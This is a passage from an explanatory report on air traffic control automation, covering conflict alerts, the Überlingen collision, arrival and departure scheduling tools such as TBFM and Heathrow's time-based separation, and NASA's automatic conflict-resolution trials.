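The last difference may explain why false alarms led controllers to neglect URET's alerts but apparently not the short-term ones.

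Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts at American en route centres were nuisances, as were 44 percent at facilities handling traffic near airports. They based these estimates on how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. A true alert may need no response, which may be one reason their en route figure is higher than the 47 percent false alert rate that Wickens and colleagues found.

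False alerts were far more common in one West African upper-airspace system. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined all 315 short-term conflict alerts the system produced in 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false, nearly one a day. According to the full paper, controllers may come to disregard such alerts, especially if they sound the same as the system's other alarms. Controllers there also used a conflict probe and tools that checked whether aircraft were keeping to their routes and levels to anticipate conflicts. Findings from centres where about half the alerts are true may not apply to a system like this one.

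### Überlingen: an alert that was switched off

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 passenger aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The Zurich centre was controlling both aircraft. Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU) published the official account, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, in 2004.

Technicians at Zurich were changing the sector layout that night, and at 21:13 UTC they switched the controllers' displays to a fallback mode. This removed the visual short-term conflict alert and the automatic matching of radar targets with flight plans. Controllers had to keep aircraft 7 miles apart instead of 5. Ten minutes later, the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres also went out of service.

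One of the two controllers on duty had gone to rest, as was usual on quiet nights. The other was working alone, using two radio frequencies and two screens with different scales. A delayed Airbus was approaching Friedrichshafen, a fault in the backup telephone system kept the controller from phoning the airport, and the controller paid little attention to the two aircraft at 36,000 feet.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
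|---|---|
| About 21:33:00 | The visual alert would have appeared on both Zurich screens |
| 21:33:24 | The neighbouring Karlsruhe centre's own alert goes off |
| 21:33:49 | Last moment for an instruction that would preserve the required separation |
| Just before 21:34:56 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS in the two cockpits tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
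| 21:35:00 | An audible conflict alert sounds at Zurich, but nobody hears it |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller does not hear them |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

The visual alert should have given ample warning, about two and a half minutes before the aircraft met. It normally appeared two minutes before two aircraft would come within 6.5 miles of each other, and these two were closing at about 710 knots, so they would cover the last 6.5 miles in about 33 seconds. The audible alert still worked, but it sounded only once, when the aircraft were already 6.5 miles apart.

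Karlsruhe's controllers got a warning in time. They telephoned Zurich eleven times but could not get through. The rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller before contacting aircraft outside their own area.

The Zurich controller knew about the larger separation standard. The BFU's findings state that he was unaware that the alert was off, but its summary says he remembered this only later. The display did not automatically indicate that the alert was off. A memorandum announced the fallback mode without specifying which functions controllers would lose, and neither controller had read the written instructions. Most of the Zurich controllers the BFU interviewed were also not fully familiar with the mode's effects.

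Überlingen is weak evidence of complacency. According to the BFU, the controller reacted late because of the Airbus and the telephone fault, and there is no evidence that he had stopped scanning because he expected the alert to warn him. The accident does show why a disabled alert is harder to deal with than a false one. A controller can check a false alert against the radar, but a blank alert display looks the same whether there is no conflict or the alert is off. The BFU suggests that he might have planned more cautiously if he had known the alert was disabled.

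The BFU did not list the missing alert among the causes. It considered the fallback radar adequate for safe operations, and held that air traffic control must be able to work without a conflict alert. The immediate causes it named were the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending after TCAS told them to climb. It also cited inconsistent TCAS rules and a management that had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night. Yet the BFU concluded that the visual alert would have drawn the controller's attention to the two aircraft early enough to prevent the loss of separation. A second controller at the screens might also have noticed them in time.

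## Sequencing arrivals and departures: NASA's schedulers and Heathrow's spacing tool

Arrival schedulers go further than conflict probes because they propose decisions. A scheduler gives each aircraft a place in the landing order and a time to reach the runway, and sometimes suggests a speed that will get it there on time. Europeans usually call such a program an arrival manager, and the take-off equivalent a departure manager. Controllers still give every clearance and remain responsible for separation. The systems in this section are mainly rule-based or optimising software.

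### How a program works out a landing schedule

The program first estimates when each aircraft would land if nothing delayed it, using trajectory prediction much like a conflict probe's. It then puts the aircraft in order and works down the list. If e is an aircraft's estimated landing time and s is the gap it needs behind the aircraft ahead, its scheduled time t is:

t = max(e, t of the aircraft ahead + s)

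The delay is t − e. Because of wake turbulence, the gap depends on the types of both aircraft.

Suppose that aircraft A, B and C could land at 0, 60 and 90 seconds, and that A and C are heavy and B is medium. For illustration, a medium aircraft needs 120 seconds behind a heavy one, and a heavy aircraft needs 90 seconds behind another heavy one and 70 seconds behind a medium one.

| Order | A lands | B lands | C lands | Total delay |
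|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (first come, first served) | 0 s | 120 s | 190 s | 160 s |
| A, C, B | 0 s | 210 s | 90 s | 150 s |

Swapping B and C cuts the total delay by 10 seconds. But B now has all of the remaining delay, 150 seconds instead of 60, and the last landing comes 20 seconds later.

Whether those 20 seconds matter depends on which aircraft comes next. If it is a heavy aircraft that is ready to land, it will land at 280 seconds in either case, because it needs 90 seconds behind C but only 70 behind B. The swap then doesn't delay the following traffic, though B's airline may still object.

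Three aircraft can land in six orders, and ten aircraft in more than 3.6 million, so researchers have put much effort into searching these orders efficiently. *A Dantzig-Wolfe Reformulation for Automated Aircraft Arrival Routing and Scheduling* (2025), for example, describes a program that optimises routes and landing times together. The tests used real arrivals from two early-morning hours, with 33 aircraft in the first and 16 in the second. In some runs, the researchers treated about a quarter of the aircraft as light, so the program had to handle two wake categories.

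The best landing order can change within five minutes, because estimated arrival times change as aircraft approach. Each change to the order makes work for controllers who have already started to carry out the old plan. Schedulers therefore freeze an aircraft's time at some point, even though the final order may be slightly worse than the best one.

Controllers then have to turn the delay into instructions. If C has 100 nautical miles to fly at 400 knots, it needs 15 minutes. Slowing it by 10 percent, to 360 knots, adds the 100 seconds of delay it gets under first come, first served. Over the last 20 miles, at 200 knots, a 10 percent reduction adds only 40 seconds. A controller who learns of the delay that late has to turn the aircraft off its route to lengthen its path, or put it in a holding pattern. Much of the benefit of a scheduler comes from assigning the delay early enough for a speed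 change to absorb it.

### From the Traffic Management Advisor to Time Based Flow Management

American controllers traditionally regulated streams of traffic by distance. A "miles-in-trail" restriction might require 15 miles between successive aircraft heading for the same airport. The rule is simple to apply, but it can delay aircraft even when the runway has a free slot.

NASA developed a scheduler called the Traffic Management Advisor, which assigned times to arriving aircraft, and the FAA deployed it between 1996 and 2008. The FAA then upgraded it to Time Based Flow Management (TBFM), which all 20 en route centres had by 2013. *Enabling Performance-Based Navigation Arrivals* (Robinson, Thipphavong and Johnson, 2015) describes how TBFM works. It predicts each aircraft's path, chooses runways to minimise total delay, and calculates a landing order. It then sets times for each aircraft to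 cross the runway threshold and a "meter fix", a point near the edge of the terminal airspace. Terminal airspace extends roughly 60 miles around an airport, and a separate group of controllers handles it.

En route controllers see how much delay each aircraft has to absorb before the meter fix. A later addition also suggests speeds to them before each aircraft begins its descent. These suggestions are at step four on the ten-step scale of automation, since the controller can ignore them. The scheduled times are harder to ignore because other facilities plan around them.

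People also control how the scheduler runs. Under the FAA's *Section 25. Time-Based Flow Management (TBFM)*, the facility managing the arrivals chooses the settings and decides when metering starts and stops. Its traffic managers can recalculate times that the program has already frozen. If facilities disagree, the FAA's national command centre decides. Under the same rules, facilities are to use TBFM "to the maximum extent feasible" rather than miles-in-trail.

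### Why many controllers ignored the times

Controllers had often not used the system this way. In 2015 auditors from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, visited seven en route centres and seven terminal facilities. Their report, *FAA Has Not Effectively Deployed Controller Automation Tools* (2015), put the cost of developing and deploying time-based tools at more than $675 million over more than 15 years, and called their use "fragmented and inconsistent".

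Staff at all seven en route centres reported technical problems. The timer that showed each aircraft's remaining delay was erratic. A controller might slow an aircraft to lose two minutes, then find that the figure had changed and have to make another radio call. Controllers told the auditors that the timer added to their work, and many were reluctant to rely on it.

The predicted times were least accurate in bad weather, when aircraft left their planned routes to fly around storms. Facilities then switched the system off or ignored it, even though airports most need help with arrivals when storms have closed some routes. URET's predictions also suffered when aircraft left their planned routes.

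Controllers at six of the seven centres said that TBFM increased their workload. One reason was that a controller might space traffic by time for one airport and by distance for another, and had to switch between the two methods. From January 2012 to December 2013, controllers filed at least 54 voluntary safety reports about problems with TBFM or its predecessor. In two of them, controllers linked a change from distance to time in heavy traffic with distraction and a loss of separation. Voluntary reports are a poor measure of how common such events are, and 54 in two years is not many for a system installed across the country. But these reports indicate that a scheduler can affect safety, even though it has no part in separating aircraft.

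Some of the reasons had little to do with the software. The FAA had run no national training programme for controllers during testing and deployment, so staff at each facility taught themselves. Three facilities that the auditors visited had a working system but nobody assigned to manage it. Neighbouring centres used different settings, and Oakland could not count on Los Angeles, Salt Lake City or Seattle to help space out the traffic for San Francisco. Scheduling depends on this help because a centre close to the airport receives aircraft too late to absorb much of the delay just by slowing them.

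En route controllers did the extra work, while the smoother flow was meant to help terminal controllers and save airlines fuel. Yet terminal controllers were often dissatisfied. At four of the seven terminal facilities, they complained that aircraft on new, smoother descent routes closed up on each other near the runway, and they blamed how centres using TBFM had spaced them.

The evidence on savings was mixed. MITRE estimated that new routes at Houston, with smoother descents that TBFM made easier to fly, would save airlines $6.1 million a year in fuel, near the bottom of its earlier forecast of $5.8 million to $16.7 million. MITRE also found that TBFM might be adding delay, but did not subtract the cost of that delay from its estimate.

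### Metering at Washington after the 2025 collision

Ten years after the audit, Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, one of the country's most congested, still had no metering. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near the airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and found that the FAA had installed TBFM equipment but not activated the system for the airport. According to the NTSB's *Air Traffic Control Presentation* (2026), American Airlines testified that TBFM "smooths out the volume" at other hubs.

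Controllers had complained about this before the accident. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in May 2023 the area's terminal facility asked to reduce arrivals on the main runway from 36 an hour to 32, partly because it could not meter the traffic to keep the required four miles between arrivals.

The findings section of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) lists the causes of the collision that the NTSB determined, beginning with the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach path. One of the contributing factors it lists is an unsustainable arrival rate, which had strained the tower's controllers. Metering could have made the stream of arrivals more even, but it would not have kept the helicopter away from the airliner.

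The NTSB (2026) recommended in February 2026 that the FAA "fully implement" TBFM at the terminal facility and the towers it serves. According to the FAA's *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair*, Washington's en route centre and its supporting facilities had already started to schedule departures with the system in October 2025. The House bill also contains a section on TBFM. In September 2026 the FAA began a soft launch of SMART, a separate tool for planning traffic further ahead, at three Washington-area airports (Aero Crew News, *FAA Launches AI Traffic Management System at Three DC-Area Airports*, 2026).

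### Slot markers for terminal controllers

The complaints about aircraft closing up near the runway suggest a gap in TBFM, which calculated landing times that terminal controllers could not see. The controllers chose the runway and landing order themselves and spaced aircraft mostly by turning them, often with a stepped descent that burned extra fuel.

The FAA had tried twice to fill this gap. It installed the passive Final Approach Spacing Tool in 1999 but never fully deployed it, because the software was immature and hard to adapt to each site, and controllers did not accept it. It spent 11 years and $7.5 million on a second tool, the Relative Position Indicator, before stopping work in 2013. The FAA said that tool did not meet the needs of controllers at busy airports.

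NASA developed Terminal Sequencing and Spacing, which the FAA abbreviates as TSAS. It extends the TBFM schedule to the points near the airport where streams of traffic merge. On each stretch, it assigns no more delay than an aircraft can absorb by changing speed. This limit is 40 to 60 seconds on some routes into the airport but less than 15 seconds for an aircraft coming straight in, according to Robinson and colleagues. En route controllers therefore have to deliver aircraft to the terminal boundary within about 30 to 40 seconds of the schedule. An earlier version of TSAS supported 10 percent more landings in simulation, according to *Evaluation of the Terminal Precision Scheduling and Spacing System*.

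The terminal controller's display shows a circle, the "slot marker", moving along each aircraft's planned route. The circle is where the aircraft would be if it were on schedule. An aircraft behind its circle is late and one in front is early, so the controller can see the error without reading a time. The program can also suggest a speed to get the aircraft back on schedule. If no reasonable speed would do that, it shows how early or late the aircraft is instead.

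NASA ran 16 human-in-the-loop trials between 2012 and 2014, with 41 terminal controllers and more than 500 hours of simulation. Robinson and colleagues pooled seven of these trials, all based on Phoenix, and measured how often suitably equipped aircraft could follow their published arrival route without the controller turning them off it.

| What the controllers had | Flights that stayed on their route |
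|---|---|
| Metering to the terminal boundary, as in current operations | 42% |
| Metering to the runway, but no schedule on terminal displays | 68% |
| The same, with slot markers, runway and landing order displayed | About 92% |
| The same, with speed advisories and all other tools | About 92% |

The schedule improved the result even when terminal controllers could not see it, because en route controllers delivered the aircraft at better-spaced times. Showing terminal controllers slot markers and the landing order improved the result by about as much again. Adding the remaining tools, including suggested speeds, made no significant difference. Once controllers could see where an aircraft should be, they apparently needed little help getting it there. They called the slot marker the most useful of the new tools and more useful than the automation they already had.

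Spacing also became more regular. In three comparisons, the error range that covered 95 percent of aircraft pairs narrowed from ±31 seconds to ±24, from ±33 to ±23, and from ±49 to ±32. Smaller errors allow a scheduler to plan smaller buffers, so the runway can take slightly more aircraft. Controllers said their workload was acceptable and often lower with the tools.

These results call for some caution, partly because NASA was testing its own system. About three-quarters of the controllers were retired, and many of those had used the tools in earlier trials. In the largest comparison, controllers worked the traffic without the tools in July 2013 and the same traffic with them in September 2013 and April 2014, so practice may have helped them. Practice alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 42 to 92 percent, but it could account for part of the smaller improvement in spacing. Between 90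 and 95 percent of the simulated aircraft could fly the satellite-based routes, which also made the task easier.

Real terminal displays would also have to combine slot markers with other new aids. Bienert, Borade and colleagues tested ways of showing the markers alongside cones that warn the controller when an aircraft is closing on the one ahead. A slot marker shows the aircraft's scheduled position and a cone shows how much room it needs, so a controller may see two different targets for the same aircraft.

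The good results did not lead to quick deployment. The FAA planned to introduce TSAS in 2018, then in 2019. A later FAA list of milestones marked it "On hold" in the Northwest Mountain and Southwest areas. The agency's current rules define TSAS and describe its benefits, but refer readers to a TSAS notice "when available". As of 2026, no American terminal facility seems to use it in daily operations.

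Budgets, which the auditors cited in 2015, explain some of the delay. But TSAS also depended on TBFM working well upstream, and many en route controllers at the time ignored the times it produced. In the simulations, en route controllers followed the schedule. Where they don't, aircraft will reach terminal controllers too far from their circles for speed changes to close the distance.

### Holding departures at the gate in Charlotte

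A departure manager is a program that handles the queue for take-off. If ten aircraft leave their gates together and the runway can take one every 90 seconds, the tenth waits 13.5 minutes with its engines running. The program can instead hold it at the gate for ten of those minutes, a method known as surface metering. The aircraft takes off at the same time and burns less fuel. The remaining 3.5 minutes are a reserve, because taxi times vary and an empty queue would leave the runway idle. A larger reserve makes idle time less likely but saves less fuel.

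NASA tried this at Charlotte Douglas International Airport in North Carolina, in a project called Airspace Technology Demonstration 2 (ATD-2). Charlotte suited the experiment because its flights came in nine waves a day, which let passengers connect but created queues. The airport handled about 1,600 landings and take-offs daily. According to a NASA briefing, the team introduced the system in steps. It connected the data systems of the organisations involved in September 2017, began scheduling departures into the traffic overhead in October, and began surface metering in November. The evaluation of this first phase ran until September 2018.

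Scheduling departures into the overhead traffic is a separate problem from managing the queue. A flight from Charlotte may have to join a stream of aircraft that is already in the air and nearly full. The tower has to agree with the en route centre on a take-off time that will bring the flight to a gap in the stream. ATD-2 automated much of this coordination, but controllers still cleared the aircraft for take-off.

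AIN's *NASA Transfers Revolutionary ATM Tech to FAA* (2021) reports that the tools helped save more than 275,000 gallons of fuel during testing at Charlotte. Charlotte had about 800 departures a day, so the saving would average just under one gallon per departure over a year, and less over the actual testing period, which was longer. Aircraft that the system held saved more than this average, because metering applied only when a queue was likely. *Benefits of surface departure metering* (Coupe, 2019) reports the savings up to July 2019 alongside punctuality figures, to support NASA's view that holding flights at the gate did no harm elsewhere. Like the TSAS results, this is the developer's own evaluation.

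ATD-2 relied on people who had more reason to cooperate than those TBFM relied on. According to NASA, American Airlines directs the aircraft near the terminal at Charlotte on behalf of all carriers, so the company whose staff held flights at the gate also saved most of the fuel. En route controllers using TBFM got no comparable benefit from slowing an aircraft for an airport in another centre's airspace.

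The FAA planned to bring surface metering to 27 airports through the Terminal Flight Data Manager (TFDM), a larger programme that also replaces paper flight strips in towers with electronic ones. By March 2024, electronic strips were in use at seven sites, according to the FAA's *NAC Meeting Presentation* (2024). That July, AIN (2024) reported that a DOT audit had found the programme nearly three years late and its costs up 20 percent. The FAA deployed TFDM at a thirteenth site in October 2025. The FAA's *Terminal Flight Data Manager (TFDM)* gives a target of 89 sites by 2029, but the schedule it refers to covers only 49.

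Tower controllers may also have trouble with the display. The DOT Office of Inspector General recommended that the FAA resolve "human factors issues" in how the new system presents critical flight information to controllers, and review whether they need more training with realistic scenarios.

### Time-based separation at Heathrow

London Heathrow's spacing tool deals with a narrower problem, the distance between aircraft on final approach. In 2003 the airport, British Airways and NATS examined the causes of delay and holding there. Headwinds were one cause, according to NATS's *The history of time based separation* (2025).

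Under the old rules, controllers kept a fixed distance between two aircraft whatever the wind. At a ground speed of 150 knots, an aircraft covers 4 nautical miles in 96 seconds, which allows 37.5 landings an hour. In a strong headwind, its ground speed may drop to 120 knots. The same 4 miles then takes 120 seconds, and the runway can accept only 30 aircraft an hour. If controllers keep the 96 seconds constant instead, the aircraft need to be only 3.2 miles apart:

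distance = ground speed × time = 120 × 96/3,600 = 3.2 nautical miles

The actual loss at Heathrow was in the same proportion. NATS's *World first ‘Time Based Separation’ goes live at Heathrow* gives about 40 landings in a normal hour and 32 in a windy one. Heathrow was essentially full, so it had no quiet period later in the day to catch up.

A shorter distance can be safe because wake spacing is mainly meant to give the disturbed air time to sink, drift away and weaken. Wind tends to speed this up. The separate radar minimum still applies because it protects against collision and depends on distance.

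NATS and Lockheed Martin, whose part of the business later passed to Leidos, introduced time-based separation in March 2015. The program uses live wind data from aircraft to calculate the spacing for each pair, and marks on the approach controller's display how close the following aircraft may come to the one ahead. The controller still issues speeds and turns to bring the aircraft to the mark. The program works in every wind, and according to SESAR's *Time Based Separation at Heathrow Airport*, spacing is slightly larger than before in still air or a tailwind. At a ground speed of 160 knots, 96 seconds corresponds to about 4.3 miles.

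AIN's *Time Based Separation Pays* (2015) quotes NATS's first results, which compared two days. On 30 March 2015, in a 35-knot headwind, controllers landed two more aircraft an hour than in similar conditions on 2 March, before the switch to time-based separation, and delays were half as long. Two days are too few to be convincing, because delay also depends on how many aircraft arrive and when. Later figures cover much longer periods. NATS's *Enhanced time based separation scheduled for arrival early 2018* reported 62 percent less arrival delay from headwinds since the switch. NATS's *Celebrating 10 years of Time-Based Separation, delivering environmental and operational benefits* gives the same percentage and adds that aircraft spent 1.5 million fewer minutes in holding patterns, or about 410 minutes a day.

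NATS calculated these benefits itself, and some of the fall in holding may be due to extended arrival management, which Heathrow also introduced. Under that system, controllers in neighbouring airspace slow aircraft that would otherwise hold near London. Flying's *Air Traffic Control in London Improves Again* credited the two changes together with cutting average holding from 8.5 minutes in 2014 to 7.5 in 2016. This objection applies less to the 62 percent figure, which covers only delay from headwinds, the kind the tool was designed to reduce. The calculation above also gives a clear reason to expect a large effect.

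There is much less public data on safety. NATS describes time-based separation as proven to work safely, but its announcements are mostly about delay, landing rates and fuel. The most relevant figures would be how often aircraft met another's wake, came too close on final approach, or had to abandon a landing, compared with earlier years in similar winds. Ten years of daily use without an obvious problem is somewhat reassuring, but would not reveal a small increase in rare events.

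Heathrow's approach controllers had several reasons to accept their spacing tool that American en route controllers did not have for TBFM. Like the slot marker, the tool shows controllers a position on the screen to aim for, so they do not have to convert a delay in seconds into a speed or turn. They already spaced aircraft by distance on final approach and could keep doing so. The tool depends on the wind over the last few miles, which landing aircraft measure continuously, while TBFM has to predict a flight several hundred miles from the airport. A controller can also use the mark without help from another centre. Extended arrival management, which does need that help, reduced average holding by only about a minute, even with time-based separation in place.

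### Spacing by aircraft pair, and machine learning

NATS and Leidos now market the Heathrow system and its successors as Intelligent Approach. In December 2024 NATS introduced a version called Pairwise, which NATS's *Mind the gap* (2024) described as a world first. Conventional wake rules sort aircraft into a few categories, and each gap has to be safe for the worst combination in its category. Pairwise sets each gap for the two specific aircraft types involved, so the gap is often smaller.

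NATS compared the first six months with the same period a year earlier. Average arrival delay fell by almost 20 percent, and the share of arrivals with no delay rose by more than six percentage points. At peak times, Pairwise helped to raise the landing rate by more than one aircraft an hour. The comparison is easier because Heathrow caps total flights, so traffic cannot have changed much. But the weather may have differed, and a windier or foggier spring in 2024 would explain some of the improvement. The higher landing rate is probably the more reliable result, because the tool affects it more directly than it affects delay.

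Machine learning could reduce the gaps further by improving predictions of how aircraft slow down. Two aircraft that are 90 seconds apart are 4 miles apart at 160 knots, but only 3.5 miles apart once both have slowed to 140. If the required minimum is 3.5 miles, the controller has to space them 4 miles apart while both are still flying at 160 knots. Landing speeds vary with aircraft type, weight and airline, so controllers add a buffer in case the second aircraft closes up more than expected. A model trained on past landings could estimate these speeds more accurately, which would allow a smaller buffer. That buffer would still need to allow for landings unlike those in the model's data.

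NATS's public accounts describe calculations from live wind data and known aircraft types, but they don't make clear whether any version in use at Heathrow relies on a learned model. *A Data-Driven Model Predictive Control Framework for Multi-Aircraft TMA Routing* (2025) describes a system, tested in simulation, that learns traffic patterns from radar tracks, flight plans and weather, and uses them to forecast arrivals. An optimiser then chooses landing times, routes and speeds, and repeats the calculation as the simulated traffic develops. The learned part only makes the forecast, while explicit rules in the optimiser determine which schedules are allowed. At an airport, a poor forecast from such a system would mainly cause delay, as long as controllers or other software still checked separation.

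## NASA's trials of automatic conflict resolution

Arrival schedulers leave controllers to keep aircraft apart. In the early 2000s Heinz Erzberger, a scientist at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, proposed having software do this too. Under his Advanced Airspace Concept, a computer on the ground would detect conflicts, choose resolutions and send them to aircraft by data link, without asking a controller. The FAA had wanted much the same from AERA twenty years earlier. NASA built a working resolver and tested it with controllers at up to three times then-current traffic levels.

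NASA's trials aimed to increase capacity. American traffic was then forecast to triple by 2025, and controllers' workload seemed to limit how many aircraft a sector could handle. If a controller has to approve every resolution, the work still grows with the traffic, so Erzberger, in *Automated Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Control*, expected the gain to come from removing that approval. In an early NASA simulation of the Cleveland centre, automatic detection and resolution slowed the growth of delay as demand rose. But removing workload is bound to help in any simulation that assumes workload limits traffic, so the result is little evidence of safety.

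### How the resolver works

NASA later called the resolver the Autoresolver. It is a rule-based program that uses calculation to fill in the details, and involves no machine learning. Erzberger describes the steps:

1. A conflict probe supplies a pair of aircraft and the time until they would lose separation. The resolver matches the pair to one of 12 types of conflict, eight of which involve an aircraft arriving at an airport.
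2. Rules for that type rank the possible manoeuvres, which are changes of route, level or speed by one of the two aircraft. The rules come partly from controllers' practice and partly from studies of which manoeuvres cause least delay.
3. The resolver works out a simplified version of the top-ranked manoeuvre, including the aircraft's return to its original route. A trajectory model then simulates the flight in detail, using the aircraft's performance and the wind.
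4. The probe checks the simulated path against all other traffic. If the path leaves the original conflict unsolved or creates a new one within 12 minutes, the resolver goes back to step 3 with the next manoeuvre.

The resolver normally waits until a conflict is eight minutes away, because earlier predictions are too often wrong. If no manoeuvre works, it tries again every two minutes. On its last attempt it accepts a path that is clear for only five minutes.

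The original version stopped at the first manoeuvre that passed the check. The version that Erzberger, Lauderdale and Chu, in *Automated Conflict Resolution, Arrival Management and Weather Avoidance for ATM*, describe keeps searching, tries both aircraft, and picks the successful manoeuvre with the least delay. Suppose A and B are in conflict and the resolver finds three candidates (the delays are invented):

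| Candidate | Delay | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| A takes a shortcut past a bend in its route | −20 s | Conflict with a third aircraft |
| A climbs 2,000 feet, then returns to its level | 10 s | Clear |
| B turns to pass behind A | 25 s | Clear |

The newer version chooses the climb. The original would have chosen the turn if its rules ranked turns first, as they did in NASA's first trial. A shortcut that passes the check is usually chosen because it saves time. According to Tech Briefs, some rules can still override the comparison, for example by favouring one of the aircraft.

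For most turns the resolver uses a neat piece of geometry. Take an aircraft flying at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute, that is to rejoin its route 80 miles ahead. To lose one minute it has to fly 88 miles instead of 80. If it does so by way of one extra waypoint, the distances from that waypoint to the two ends must add up to 88 miles. All such waypoints lie on an ellipse. The one halfway along is 44 miles from each end, and its distance from the direct route is:

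√(44² − 40²) ≈ 18 nautical miles

If a third aircraft is in the way, the resolver can move the waypoint along the ellipse without changing the delay. This matters most for arrivals, which must avoid other traffic and reach a given point on time.

### TSAFE, the short-range layer

If the resolver has not found a solution by the time a conflict is one to two minutes away, it passes the conflict to a separate program, the Tactical Separation Assured Flight Environment (TSAFE). TSAFE also looks for close conflicts itself. A conflict that first appears this late suggests that the first program has failed or that an aircraft has left its expected path. A backup that relied on the same trajectory model might fail for the same reason. Erzberger and Heere's *Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts* therefore gives TSAFE a self-contained resolution method. It needs only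 positions, speeds and headings, and considers only turns at constant speed followed by straight flight.

Close conflicts also need different mathematics. The main resolver starts by assuming that an aircraft can change heading instantly, then corrects the error by trial. That works when the conflict is several minutes away. But an aircraft with speed V and bank angle φ turns in a circle of radius R, where g is the acceleration of gravity:

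R = V² / (g tan φ)

An aircraft flying at 480 knots with a normal bank of 15 degrees has a turn radius of about 12.5 nautical miles and takes 37 seconds to turn through 22.5 degrees. With a minute left to resolve a conflict, that turn uses more than half the available time.

TSAFE compares 12 possible manoeuvres and looks for the smallest turn that preserves separation. Either aircraft can turn left or right at 15 or 30 degrees of bank, or both can turn at once at 30 degrees. In an example from Erzberger and Heere, two aircraft are converging at right angles at 400 and 480 knots and would lose separation in about 73 seconds. A 22.5-degree turn by the faster one keeps them 5 miles apart. A minute later, no turn can preserve that distance, so TSAFE picks the manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft furthest apart. Both turn sharply and stay 4.5 miles apart.

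Erzberger and Heere also proposed using TSAFE by itself, with controllers otherwise working as they do now. Two minutes before a loss of separation, it would show the controller the conflict and the planned turn. The controller could block the turn, order it at once, or do nothing. If the controller had done nothing with one minute left, TSAFE would send the instruction to the cockpit as a spoken message, overriding the controller's last clearance. This is step six on the ten-step scale of automation. For conflicts detected with less than a minute left, TSAFE would act without waiting and tell the controller at the same time, which is close to step seven.

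Under the proposal, if TSAFE acted on a late conflict and failed, the controller would generally not be responsible, unless the controller's own clearance in the last minute had caused the conflict. Controllers would also face no penalty for deliberately leaving a conflict to TSAFE. This seems risky, because TSAFE would no longer be a backup if controllers routinely left conflicts to it. Erzberger and Heere called it a safety net but also expected it to let controllers handle more traffic, a use that EUROCONTROL's rules for safety nets forbid.

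### The first trial: manual, on request and automatic

Thomas Prevot's group at Ames ran the first human-in-the-loop trial of the resolver in August 2007. *Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels* (Homola, 2008) reports the results. Four of the nine participants were retired controllers with more than 20 years' experience. The other five were "aviation knowledgeable students", most of them pilots who had just graduated.

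Each participant worked alone on simulated airspace made up of two real sectors, which held about 30, 60 or 90 aircraft at a time. Runs lasted 30 minutes. The trial compared three ways of working:

- In manual runs, participants devised their own resolutions. They had automatic conflict detection and a trial planning tool, so they had more help than most controllers had in 2007.
- In on-request runs, they could also ask the resolver for a solution, then accept, change or reject it.
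- In automatic runs, the resolver did everything by itself.

| Measure | Manual | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of separation per run, present-day traffic | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Double traffic | 1.81 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Triple traffic | 28.19 | 4.13 | 3.50 |
| Average workload (1 to 7), present-day traffic | 1.05 | 1.01 | – |
| Double traffic | 2.57 | 2.06 | – |
| Triple traffic | 5.12 | 2.88 | – |

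At triple traffic, participants without the resolver's advice lost separation nearly once a minute. After each run they rated their peak workload, which averaged 6.94 out of 7. Participants stopped a run early four times, always under these conditions. One retired controller stopped both of their manual triple-traffic runs early, and Homola had to exclude this person from most of the analysis, so the manual results at triple traffic may look better than they should.

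Participants had about a seventh as many losses of separation with the resolver's advice as without it. They also caused less delay per resolution, 37 seconds compared with 81, but Homola found no statistically significant difference in total delay.

The resolver was not safe by itself. Aircraft lost separation seven times in two half-hour scenarios at triple traffic, and twice at double. Erzberger and colleagues report that in simulations without people, the resolver handled every detected conflict at up to three times current traffic, but this result excludes conflicts that the probe detected too late. The trial did not include TSAFE, which Homola expected to deal with the remaining cases along with the concept's other short-range functions.

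The comparison between modes is more reliable than the absolute numbers. Even at present-day traffic, manual runs produced one loss of separation in eight hours, far worse than real control centres. One reason may be that the display stopped highlighting a conflict two minutes before the loss, when the resolver stopped offering solutions, so participants had little chance to prevent it at the last minute. On the other hand, participants only had to resolve conflicts, not accept or hand over aircraft or talk to pilots, so real controllers would probably reach their limit at lower traffic. NASA was also testing its own concept, and ran the automatic mode only once per scenario, assuming it would always behave identically.

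As traffic rose from present-day to triple levels, the share of resolutions for which participants used the resolver rose from 73 to 96 percent, and the share of its suggestions that they changed fell from 9 to 3 percent. Yet their rating of how acceptable the suggestions were fell from 6.6 to 5.7 out of 7. Time pressure is the likely explanation. At triple traffic, participants made about 109 resolutions in 30 minutes, or one every 16 seconds, which left little time to improve on an adequate suggestion.

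### Later trials and unusual events

The Ames group then made the simulations more realistic. In early 2010, 15 active and recently retired controllers and supervisors handled heavy traffic with storms and arrival schedules, as Prevot, Homola and colleagues report in *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints* (2011). *Allocation of Functions in a Far-Term Air Traffic Control Environment*, by Homola, Martin and colleagues, describes long periods of such traffic, with the software responsible for detecting and resolving conflicts.

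Another Ames simulation compared levels of automation ranging from nearly present-day methods to nearly full automation. Overall performance was best with the most automation, which handled twice the peak capacity of the day, and the controllers found it highly acceptable. Some losses of separation still occurred.

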